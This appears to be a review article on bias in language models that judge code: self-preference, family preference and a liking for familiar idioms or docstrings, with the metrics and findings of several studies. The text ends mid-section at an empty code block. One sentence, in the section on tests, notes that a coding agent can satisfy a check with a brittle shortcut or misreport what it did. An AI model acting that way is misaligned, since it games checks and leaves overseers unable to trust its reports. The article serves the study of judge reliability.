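# Self-preference and familiar-idiom bias in language models that judge code

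## How a language model judges code

Language models write code and also grade it. A large language model used to score a piece of code, or to choose between two pieces, is called an *LLM judge*, or simply a *judge*. Researchers and software teams turned to judges because models produce code in great volume, while careful reading by experienced developers is slow and expensive. The practice is new. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) found 42 studies of judges in software engineering, with one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August.

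Much of the code that a language model judges was written by another language model, or sometimes by the same one. A judge may rate its own model's code too highly. It may also prefer code in a common style to code that is equally correct and clear but looks unusual. Either bias, if it exists, could spread through training to the code that models write, and from there to the code that people publish.

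### What the judge sees and what it returns

The judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the code and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each grade. Some prompts add a reference solution. The judge returns a verdict, often with a written explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improving the code. It reads the program as text and does not run it unless it is connected to a tool that executes programs. The text includes *surface features*, which are properties such as names, comments and layout that can change without changing what the program does.

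Suppose the task is to compute the entry fee of a sports club. Children under 18 pay 5, or nothing if they are members. Adults pay 20, or 12 as members, and people of 65 and over pay 10, or 6 as members. One programmer writes a chain of conditions:

```python
def fee(age, member):
    if age < 18 and member:
        return 0
    elif age < 18:
        return 5
    elif age < 65 and member:
        return 12
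    elif age < 65:
        return 20
    elif member:
        return 6
    else:
        return 10
```

Another programmer puts the prices in a table and lets a short loop read it:

```python
from math import inf

RULES = [
    (18,   0,  5),
    (65,  12, 20),
    (inf,  6, 10),
]

def fee(age, member):
    for below, member_fee, full_fee in RULES:
        if age < below:
            return member_fee if member else full_fee
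```

Both functions return the right fee for every age, with or without membership. The table is less common than the chain and arguably easier to check, because the club's treasurer can compare its three rows with the printed price list without tracing any branches. A reviewer could also argue that the chain is easier to check, since it is clear as written, while a reader of the table must first work out what the three numbers in each row mean.

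A judge can assess these programs in two ways. In the first, it scores a single program. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a scale from 1 to 5 and defined each grade. Their human and machine raters considered whether the answer followed the instruction and how good it was in itself before giving an overall score.

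In the second form, the judge is given both programs, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparison makes small differences easier to see, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten candidates. Scoring takes one prompt per candidate, though Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may miss fine differences and may shift when the judge model changes. For code, Wang and colleagues advise scoring over comparison. Their best judges' scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.81 when the task was to translate a program into another language, and 0.69 when it was to write a function from a description. On the second task, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference solution reached 0.66.

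Some rubrics tell the judge to reward conventional code. For translated code, Wang and colleagues' criteria included "Readability & Idiomatic Usage", under which good code had to be readable and follow the common style of its language. The criteria that He and colleagues collected from the literature also include adherence to established coding standards and best practices. A judge that marks the fee table down for being unusual is following its instructions under such a rubric. The same verdict suggests a preference of the judge's own only if the rubric leaves convention out.

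### Where judges work, and why tests do not replace them

Language models judge code most visibly in benchmarks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells a coding assistant, test each agent (a model that edits files and runs tools on its own) in 32 working sessions with simulated users. Judges then review the record of each session on five dimensions, from the end result to how pleasant the agent was to work with. The company runs the same evaluation every night to catch new faults in its product.

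Developers can also sample several programs for a problem and have a judge choose one, since a model that fails on its first try often succeeds on one of its next few. In one experiment that He and colleagues describe, a judge named FLAMe re-ranked ten samples per problem from an older code model, CodeGen-16B, and the chosen sample was correct for 31.1% of problems, up from 21.2%. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes the same step in automated programming systems, where a judge ranks candidate patches before anyone compiles or reviews them and may decide whether a patch is ready to merge or should go to a person.

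*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) lists code review among the current uses of language models, but gives no figures on how common it is. It also lists reward models, where the judge's score becomes a reward that training pushes the code-writing model to raise. He et al. report one such case, in which feedback from a judge brought the model CodeLlama-7B closer to a set of coding preferences and also made its code more often correct. A bias in the reward changes what the trained model later writes, whereas a bias in a benchmark distorts its rankings.

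Programs, unlike essays, can be run, so developers check correctness with unit tests, small programs that call a function with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The standard measure, Pass@k, records whether any of a model's first *k* attempts at a problem passes. Where good tests exist, they determine correctness far better than a judge does. In work cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo frequently misjudged whether code was correct. In another experiment they cite, a judge agreed with the truth in fewer than 42% of cases on its own and in about 72% when researchers gave it a tool for running the code.

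But good tests are often missing. Someone has to write them and set up an environment to run them, they may overlook rare inputs, and they are hard to write for some programs, such as those that collect data from changing websites. A passing test also doesn't show that code is readable. Both fee functions pass every correct test, so they get the same mark from a test suite. In *AgentLens*, agents that did better on formal checks also tended to get better marks from the judges for their end results, but the correlation across 15 agents was 0.65, so the checks left much of the variation in marks unexplained. Podivilov and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy a check with a brittle shortcut or misreport what it did.

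Apart from a judge model, only people can assess readability, and they often disagree. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators' choices between pairs of model-written code with the choices of the developers who had requested the code. On 30 shared examples, the annotators' majority matched the developer in 83% of code completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. If a judge prefers a chain of conditions to a lookup table, no test can show that it was wrong, and programmers may well disagree about which is better. This is the main reason why suspected bias in this area is hard to prove.

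### Why candidates appear in both orders

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to choose a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. It is simple to expose because the test doesn't require deciding which candidate is better. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders, with a prompt that explicitly told the judges to avoid position bias. GPT-4 chose consistently across both orders in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%, and in 75.0% it chose whichever answer came first.

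Those models are long out of use, but newer judges have the same problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges on text in several languages, found that on average they kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. For code, the judge in *CriterAlign* (2026) favored candidate A in 44.4% of its verdicts on single criteria and candidate B in 31.5%. Mittal and colleagues found that, on code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers in 68.1% of the pairs on which its choice stayed the same after the swap, but in only 55.6% overall.

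Position bias can look like a judge's preference for its own code. If a judge has no such preference but picks the first candidate 60% of the time, its own code wins 60% of comparisons when it is always placed first and 40% when it is always placed second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which correctly shows no preference. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked for each verdict twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the same candidate won both times, with a tie otherwise. Assigning the positions at random over many pairs also works and needs only one verdict per pair.

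Judging each pair of programs in both orders doubles the number of prompts, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading test items. It also corrects only for position bias. A judge that favors longer programs, comments or familiar names will favor them in either order.

### Three different claims

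*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than the quality of that output warrants. A strong model that picks its own code may be picking the better code, which would not be self-preference. The bias is clearly harmful when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the output of other models from the same developer or model line.

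The third claim is that a judge may favor code written in a familiar idiom, whether a model or a person wrote it. A *familiar idiom* is a way of writing code, including its names, layout, control flow and libraries, that is common in public code and in model output. The chain of conditions is an example. An *unconventional solution* is correct code that departs from the familiar idiom, whether or not it is clearer. The fee table is a mild example.

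Familiarity to a particular model has a standard measure, *perplexity*, which expresses how unexpected a text is to that model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. Both a model's own output and very common code written by others tend to have low perplexity, so the third claim can look like the first.

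The fee example shows how to test the three claims separately. Suppose the judge wrote the chain, a rival company's model wrote the table, and the judge picks the chain. All three claims predict that result. If a person wrote the chain and the judge wrote the table instead, a judge that favors its own code should pick the table, while one that favors common code should pick the chain. To test for family preference, the experimenter has to use code from another model in the judge's family and leave out the judge's own code. In each case the experimenter also needs to know how good the two programs are, or at least how a *neutral judge*, a third model that wrote neither, rates them.

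Published results suggest that self-preference, family preference and a preference for familiar text are distinct. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7.0. GPT-5 favored GPT-4's answers by 11.0, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, offers a possible case of family preference: the judge GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. This is weak evidence because it involves only one judge and one sibling. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text no matter who wrote it, according to the overview in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). None of these results comes from a test devoted to code.

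Even so, writers often merge the claims. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines self-preference in a table as preferring outputs "from same model family". *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, reports a family average that includes the model under test, and acknowledges that the average therefore cannot show whether the sibling model shares the preference. An earlier version of the review by He and colleagues uses "egocentric bias" to mean that models may overrate machine-written solutions relative to human ones, which is a different comparison.

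In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suggested that language models may favor their own answers when judging, and called this *self-enhancement bias*, a term from social psychology. Their paper also presented MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants. They compared how often each model won under different judges with how often it won under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the bias existed. They said it was hard to test because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

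## Telling self-preference apart from better code

Zheng and colleagues left open whether judges favor their own answers. Settling this requires knowing which answer is better. If one model solves 80 of 100 programming problems and another solves 50, the first should win more often, even when it is also the judge. For code, unit tests can show which answer is better, at least in correctness.

### Checking the judge's choices against tests

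*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tests in this way. Its eleven judges were all open models: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same rivals matters because a judge that faced only weak ones would pick itself more often than a judge that faced strong ones. The tasks were math problems, multiple-choice questions and MBPP+, a set of Python problems with extended tests.

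The judge did not know who had written each program. For code, it had to choose the more accurate of two functions or declare a tie. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. If only one verdict was a tie, the other verdict counted. If the judge chose a different function each time, the pair counted as a tie. This rule is looser than that of Zheng and colleagues, who required a program to win both times.

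From the verdicts Chen and colleagues compute three quantities. For a single rival, let *D* be the set of problems and *D*₁ the problems on which exactly one of the two programs passes the tests. The *self-preference ratio* is the share of all problems on which the judge picks its own program:

$$\text{SPR}=\frac{\#\{x\in D:\ \text{judge picks own}\}}{\#D}$$

The *legitimate self-preference ratio* starts from the judge's choices of its own program within *D*₁ and gives the share that were correct:

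$$\text{LSPR}=\frac{\#\{x\in D_1:\ \text{judge picks own, own is correct}\}}{\#\{x\in D_1:\ \text{judge picks own}\}}$$

The *harmful self-preference propensity* starts from the problems on which only the rival was right and gives the share on which the judge picked its own wrong program anyway:

$$\text{HSPP}=\frac{\#\{x\in D_1:\ \text{judge picks own, rival is correct}\}}{\#\{x\in D_1:\ \text{rival is correct}\}}$$

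With seven rivals, each quantity is the unweighted average of seven such fractions. An invented example with 100 problems and one rival shows how the quantities differ.

| Which programs are correct | Problems | Judge picks own | Judge picks rival's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Only the judge's | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival's | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
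| Total | 100 | 45 | 18 | 37 |

The judge picks its own program 45 times, so its self-preference ratio is 45%. On the 30 problems with exactly one correct program, it picks its own 24 times and is right in 18 of them, so the legitimate share is 75%. Only the rival solved 10 of those 30 problems, and the judge picks its own program on 6 of the 10, so its harmful propensity is 60%. It picks the correct program on 21 of the 30 problems, so its judging accuracy is 70%.

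A high legitimate share doesn't show that a judge can tell good code from bad, because the share also rises with the judge's skill at writing code. On those 30 problems, a judge that always picked its own program would be right 20 times, for a legitimate share of 67%. A judge that tossed a coin would have the same share on average. The harmful propensity separates the two, at 100% for the first judge and 50% for the second.

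### What the coding problems showed

Across the eleven judges, models that solved more MBPP+ problems also judged code more accurately (a correlation of 0.899). Models with greater coding skill also picked their own code more often (a correlation of 0.771 between coding skill and the self-preference ratio). Chen and colleagues conclude that most self-preference in strong models is legitimate.

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model, picked its own program over Llama-3.2-1B's on 52.9% of the problems but over GPT-4o's on only 6.9%, so its verdicts did depend on the opponent. When it picked itself and one program was wrong, it was right 97.6% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B and 40.0% of the time against GPT-4o. Weak opponents therefore raised its average legitimate share of 85.1% considerably.

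Chen and colleagues report that large models show harmful self-preference on code at rates of roughly 50% to 75%, but their own averages for the five judges with at least 27 billion parameters run from 39.6% for Gemma-2-27B to 67.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. On math problems, harmful self-preference rose clearly with the judge's skill and reached 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The link was weak on code, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.4%, close to the 70-billion version. Many of the percentages behind these averages rest on few problems, because a strong judge seldom fails where a weak rival succeeds. The averages give those few cases the same weight as the more numerous ones where the judge fails and GPT-4o succeeds.

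A judge with a high propensity can still give few bad verdicts. In the invented example, the judge made 6 harmful choices in 100 comparisons. A judge that programs better might fail only 4 problems that its rival solved, and pick its own wrong program on 3 of them. Its propensity would be 75%, but it would make half as many harmful choices. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend both choosing a judge that is good at the task, which makes the harmful cases rarer, and letting it reason before the verdict, which should help in the cases that remain.

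### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, the judge answered with a single letter. Chen and colleagues then had five of the judges write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called *chain of thought*. They also tested five reasoning models, which write much longer chains. DeepSeek had made these from Llama and Qwen models of matching sizes. On the coding problems, harmful self-preference fell with chain of thought and fell further with the reasoning models.

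| Judge | Letter only | Reasoning first | Matching reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The ordinary judges wrote about 100 to 520 tokens before the verdict, and the reasoning models wrote about 1,200 to 1,500. The first two columns of figures give the cleaner comparison because the judge and its programs stay the same. Both change in the last column, where each reasoning model judges its own programs and so fails on different problems. The effect of longer reasoning on the drop therefore can't be separated from the effect of a different author. A tie also counts as not choosing oneself, so some of the improvement may come from judges declaring more ties, which is a smaller gain than picking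 the right program.

### Two correct programs

Judging accuracy, the legitimate share and the harmful propensity all exclude pairs in which both programs pass. Chen and colleagues excluded them on purpose, so that the judge had to identify the correct answer and its style preferences could not affect the result. That is a sound choice for measuring correctness, but it means these three measures can't detect a preference for one correct style over another. A judge that picked a chain of conditions over a lookup table in every such pair would get the same three scores as a judge with no style preference.

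The self-preference ratio includes those pairs but mixes them with all the others. In the invented example, 15 of the judge's 45 choices of its own program come from problems that both models solved. On those problems it chose the rival's program 10 times, and the difference might be due to a preference for style, a difference in clarity or chance. The result is harder to interpret because the prompt asks only which function is more accurate. Two correct functions should then tie, so a judge that follows the prompt would not show a preference for style.

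### Mistakes on problems the judge could not solve

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests another possible explanation for harmful self-preference, which is that the judge can't tell which program is correct. Every harmful case is, by construction, a problem that the judge failed to solve. A model that couldn't write a correct program may also be unable to recognize one, so it may guess and pick a wrong program whoever wrote it. A measure that only counts how often the judge picks its own wrong program will include these guesses as self-preference.

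Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference as an excess: the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. To measure it, they take a problem on which the judge's program is wrong and the rival's is right. They look for other models whose programs for the same problem were also wrong. The judge then compares such a program with the rival's correct one, so that none of the candidates is its own. If *s*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the judge votes for program *a* over program *b*, the self-preference on that problem is

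$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong},\ \text{rival's right}) - s(\text{another's wrong},\ \text{rival's right}).$$

The researchers average over the stand-ins when there are several, and over both orders of presentation. They read the probability from the model's output distribution instead of counting verdicts. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero.

On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs an average vote of 25.8% and other models' wrong programs about 15.5%. The difference of 10.3 percentage points is self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this comparison with 16 models on nine datasets, reproducing four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues. They report that judges' general unreliability on such problems accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. About half of the experiments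 lost statistical significance.

The introduction and conclusion make clear that 89.6% is the drop in the raw effect, but the abstract is worded so loosely that a reader could take it for the part that survives. The figure also covers more than code. It matches the average of the percentage drops that Roytburg and colleagues list for each judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some of those drops exceed 100% because the judge favored its own wrong answer less than one it hadn't written. Counting each of them as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. For the coding problems alone, the average drop is about 87%. All three averages support the conclusion that most of the raw effect is judge error.

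After the correction, seven of the eleven judges still favored their own wrong programs by a statistically significant margin, from 1.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Three of the seven have at least 70 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B (9.0 points) and Llama-3.1-70B (6.5 points). The other four judges, including Qwen2.5-32B, showed no significant preference. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates but the highest corrected one, so anyone who chose a judge for code by its raw rate could have chosen the most biased one.

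Part of the remaining excess may not be self-preference either, because two wrong programs can be wrong to different degrees. A large model's failed program may miss a single rare input while the stand-in's fails every test, and a judge would have good reason to find the first more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reran the comparison using only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in ability. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over math, knowledge and code, fell from 12.8 points with the full set of stand-ins to 7.9. Most judges' results stayed broadly similar, with larger statistical uncertainty. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own model family made little difference.

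The correction also weakens the case for chain-of-thought reasoning as a remedy. On MBPP+, the corrected self-preference of five judges ranged from 0.5 to 9.0 points without reasoning and from 0.6 to 4.1 points with it. Reasoning lowered self-preference in four of the judges and raised it slightly in Qwen2.5-32B. With reasoning, only Llama-3.3-70B's 4.1 points was statistically significant. Reasoning therefore seems to help on code, but the results elsewhere are mixed. On math problems, it doubled Qwen2.5-7B's excess from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

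Even the raw effect of reasoning depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B's harmful propensity on code fell from 50.2% to 30.1% with reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that the same judge's average vote for its own wrong program rose from 15.3% to 30.1%. Chen and colleagues count final verdicts after applying a rule for ties, while Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities, and their problem sets differ in size. A software team that turns on reasoning in its judge should expect better verdicts on code but has no firm basis for assuming that self-preference is gone.

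Like the measures it corrects, the corrected baseline uses only pairs in which one program is wrong, so it too misses a judge's taste in style. It also cancels any preference that the judge's own code and the stand-in's code satisfy equally. If both wrong programs use a familiar idiom that the judge likes, both get the same extra votes and the difference is zero. A low score therefore shows that the judge does not favor its own wrong programs in particular, but the judge may still favor familiar code.

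### Gold judgments

For pairs of correct programs, a measure of self-preference needs a standard of quality other than tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use *gold judgments*, which come from models that take no part in the comparison. Their DBG score is the rate at which the judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judges pick them:

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

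If a judge picks its own programs in 70% of pairs and neutral gold judges pick those same programs in 60%, its self-preference score is 10 points. Subtracting the gold judges' rate avoids penalizing a strong model for writing better code. The method also works where no tests exist, because the baseline comes from the gold judges.

*Beyond the Surface* used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as gold judges and settled each pair by majority vote. Its tasks were general requests to a chat assistant, questions that invite false answers, and translation from German, with no dedicated coding test. The gold judges agreed fairly well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. But models can agree because they share a preference. If all three prefer a chain of conditions to a lookup table, the chain counts as the better program, and the score does not register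 the same preference in the judge being tested. Conversely, a judge with an unusual preference that its own code happens to satisfy will seem to prefer itself.

Roytburg and colleagues also applied their corrected baseline to the data from *Beyond the Surface*. It removed about 83% of the measured self-preference in translation, 79% in general requests and 68% in questions about truthfulness. More self-preference remained than on the coding problems, as much as 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on general requests. Self-preference may be stronger where quality is a matter of opinion, as with readability, but the gold judges may also have sometimes been wrong about which answer was inferior.

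### A regression with a family effect

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, take human ratings as the standard. Their objection to simply subtracting the human score from the judge's score is that judges differ in leniency. A generous judge gives high marks to everyone, itself included, and would look biased. They therefore fit a regression that estimates each influence on the judge's score separately:

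$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the score from judge *j* and *S* is the human score for the same answer. δ measures the judge's leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and λ is the bonus it gives other models in its family. The family bracket is 0 for the judge's own answers, which keeps the two effects separate. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being assessed, and random error. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

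Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people rated each answer on the same qualities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers. Two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of both older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favor their families.

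The self-preference bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could decide which ranked higher. The estimates held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, dropped the two weakest models, or replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other model families.

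This is better evidence of family preference than the rankings of a single judge and its sibling, but it comes from question answering and summaries. The regression also assumes, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, that people and judges have the same tastes apart from self-preference, which is doubtful for code. Suppose a judge likes a comment on every line and its whole family writes code that way, but developers don't care. The regression would show both self-preference and family preference, even though the judge would give the same bonus to heavily commented code from a rival company's model or a person.

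### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which neither answer is clearly better, which the test-based studies leave out. Two models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. Human experts sorted a deliberately difficult selection of answers into groups of equal quality, and their judgments agreed with this classification for 79.8% of pairs.

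The judge sees each equal pair in both orders, and a choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times. The self-preference score is how often a judge picks its own answer minus a baseline, which is how often the same judge picks a designated answer when two other models wrote the pair. Of the 20 models, eight clearly favored themselves, nine disfavored themselves, and three scored close to zero. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.307, because it picked its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it picked its own answers only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

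The baseline handles position bias well, since a judge that flips with the order makes few firm choices in either kind of pair. It can't fully remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. Suppose a judge likes short functions and writes the shortest ones of all 20 models. When it compares two other models, the designated function is sometimes the shorter and sometimes the longer, so the taste raises the baseline about as often as it lowers it. When it compares its own work with another model's, its own function is always the shorter, so the score is positive even if the judge ignores authorship. The same would happen if a judge liked the familiar idiom and its own code followed that idiom more closely than its rivals' code did.

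The choice of models raises a smaller doubt. Yang and colleagues meant to exclude the families of the two scoring models, but they kept two Gemma models, which are made by Google, as is Gemini, one of the scorers. If Gemini scores Gemma's answers too high, some pairs counted as equal are not. Both Gemma models were among the four with the highest self-preference.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to replace an overall judgment with five narrow ones. The judge picks the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. The idea is that one attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, can less easily sway five separate comparisons than a general impression. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with substantial bias. A reduction of that size would take LongCat-Flash-Chat from 0.307 to about 0.21, still well above zero.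 Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as a judge that scores each answer separately on the same five qualities, so the gain may come partly from comparing the answers side by side. Only 3 of their 100 tasks required code, too few to show whether the remedy works for judging code.

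## Whether judges pick their own model's code

The studies that check verdicts against tests exclude pairs in which both programs are correct, and most other studies use essays, answers or translations. *Style, Not Self*, by Barkhordar and Thapa, studies code and keeps the pairs in which both programs pass. In the earlier *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found no bias towards a judge's own code except a negligible one in GPT-4.

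### A blind test on short Python functions

*Style, Not Self* uses programs written for 257 problems from MBPP, the collection of short Python exercises that MBPP+ builds on. Five models wrote the programs in March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and the open model DeepSeek-V3. Their pass rates on the tests were similar, ranging from 70% to 74%.

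Their styles differed far more. The prompt allowed comments but did not require them. GPT-5 and Gemini put a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, in every solution. Claude Haiku did so in 98% of its solutions, DeepSeek in 26% and Grok in 17%.

In September 2026, Barkhordar and Thapa had four of the models judge pairs of these solutions (Grok 4 Fast was no longer available). Each judge saw the task, its own solution and another model's solution, with the two solutions in random order and no indication of who wrote them. It had to answer A or B, so it could not declare a tie. The prompt told it to consider correctness first, then clarity, robustness and idiomatic Python, and to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness.

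### Subtracting a neutral judge's choices

Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of 254 pairs. That figure alone shows nothing, since Claude's solutions may have been better. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore gave the same pairs, in the same order, to DeepSeek, which chose Claude's solution in 64.2% of them. If both judges see that a solution is better, both choose it more often, and the advantage cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. For two authors *X* and *Y*, the combined self-preference is

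$$\Delta = P(X\text{ chosen}\mid X\text{ judges}) - P(X\text{ chosen}\mid Y\text{ judges}).$$

Here it is 75.2 − 64.2 = 11.0 percentage points. Claude may be favoring its own code, DeepSeek may be favoring its own, or both. To divide the 11 points between them, Barkhordar and Thapa brought in Gemini as a neutral judge *Z*:

$$\Delta_X = P(X\mid X) - P(X\mid Z), \qquad \Delta_Y = P(X\mid Z) - P(X\mid Y).$$

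Claude chose its own solution in 75.2% of the pairs (191), Gemini chose Claude's in 63.4% (161), and DeepSeek chose Claude's in 64.2%. Claude's own component is therefore 75.2 − 63.4 = 11.8 points, and DeepSeek's is 63.4 − 64.2 = −0.8 points. Differences in correctness don't explain the gap, since the combined figure was 11.4 points on the 228 pairs in which both solutions passed or both failed.

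The table gives the results for all four pairs of authors. The three percentages are how often each judge chose *X*'s solution, and the last three columns are in percentage points. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| *X* and *Y* | Neutral judge *Z* | *X* judges | *Z* judges | *Y* judges | *X*'s component | *Y*'s component | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, DeepSeek | Gemini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.8 | −0.8 | +11.0 |
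| Claude Haiku, Gemini | DeepSeek | 45.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | −2.7 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | Claude Haiku | 66.3% | 72.9% | 61.6% | −6.7 | +11.4 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek | Gemini | 70.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |

Only the first pair shows a clear combined self-preference. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pair, and its rivals mostly favored the same solutions by similar margins.

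### The neutral judge has tastes too

The results for Gemini and DeepSeek show how a neutral judge's preferences can create an apparent self-preference effect. DeepSeek picked its own solution over Gemini's in only 38.4% of pairs, yet its component is 11.4 points and statistically significant. This is because the neutral judge, Claude Haiku, tends to choose documented code. When exactly one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose it 76% of the time. Gemini documents everything, so Claude chose Gemini's solution more often than Gemini itself did. Compared with Claude, DeepSeek therefore seems to favor its own code, and Gemini seems to mark its own down.

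If a different neutral judge had chosen Gemini's solution in 64% of the pairs, the components would be +2.3 for Gemini and +2.4 for DeepSeek, and neither would stand out. The combined figure would still be 4.7, because the neutral judge's rate cancels out in the sum.

A neutral judge can hide an effect in the same way. If the neutral judge for Claude and DeepSeek had favored docstrings as much as Claude does, it would have chosen Claude's solution about 75% of the time. Claude's component would then have been close to zero, and the 11 points would have been attributed to DeepSeek. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore treat only the combined figure as unaffected by the neutral judge's preferences.

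The combined figure can hide bias, because it comes to zero if one judge favors its own code by 10 points and the other marks its own down by 10. Like the baseline of Yang and colleagues, it can also show self-preference when a judge only prefers some feature that its own code happens to have. When Claude compared its solutions with DeepSeek's and only one of the pair had a docstring, it chose the documented one 84% of the time, although the prompt had told it to ignore docstrings. Claude's preference for its own code disappeared against Gemini, whose solutions are also documented. A preference for documentation explains both results better than a preference for its own code does.

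### The same pairs without comments and names

To test that explanation, Barkhordar and Thapa normalized the code. Their program deletes docstrings, comments and type annotations, renames local variables and parameters to v0, v1 and so on, and prints everything in one layout. It keeps the name of the main function because the tests call it. The fee table from the introduction would come out roughly like this:

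```python
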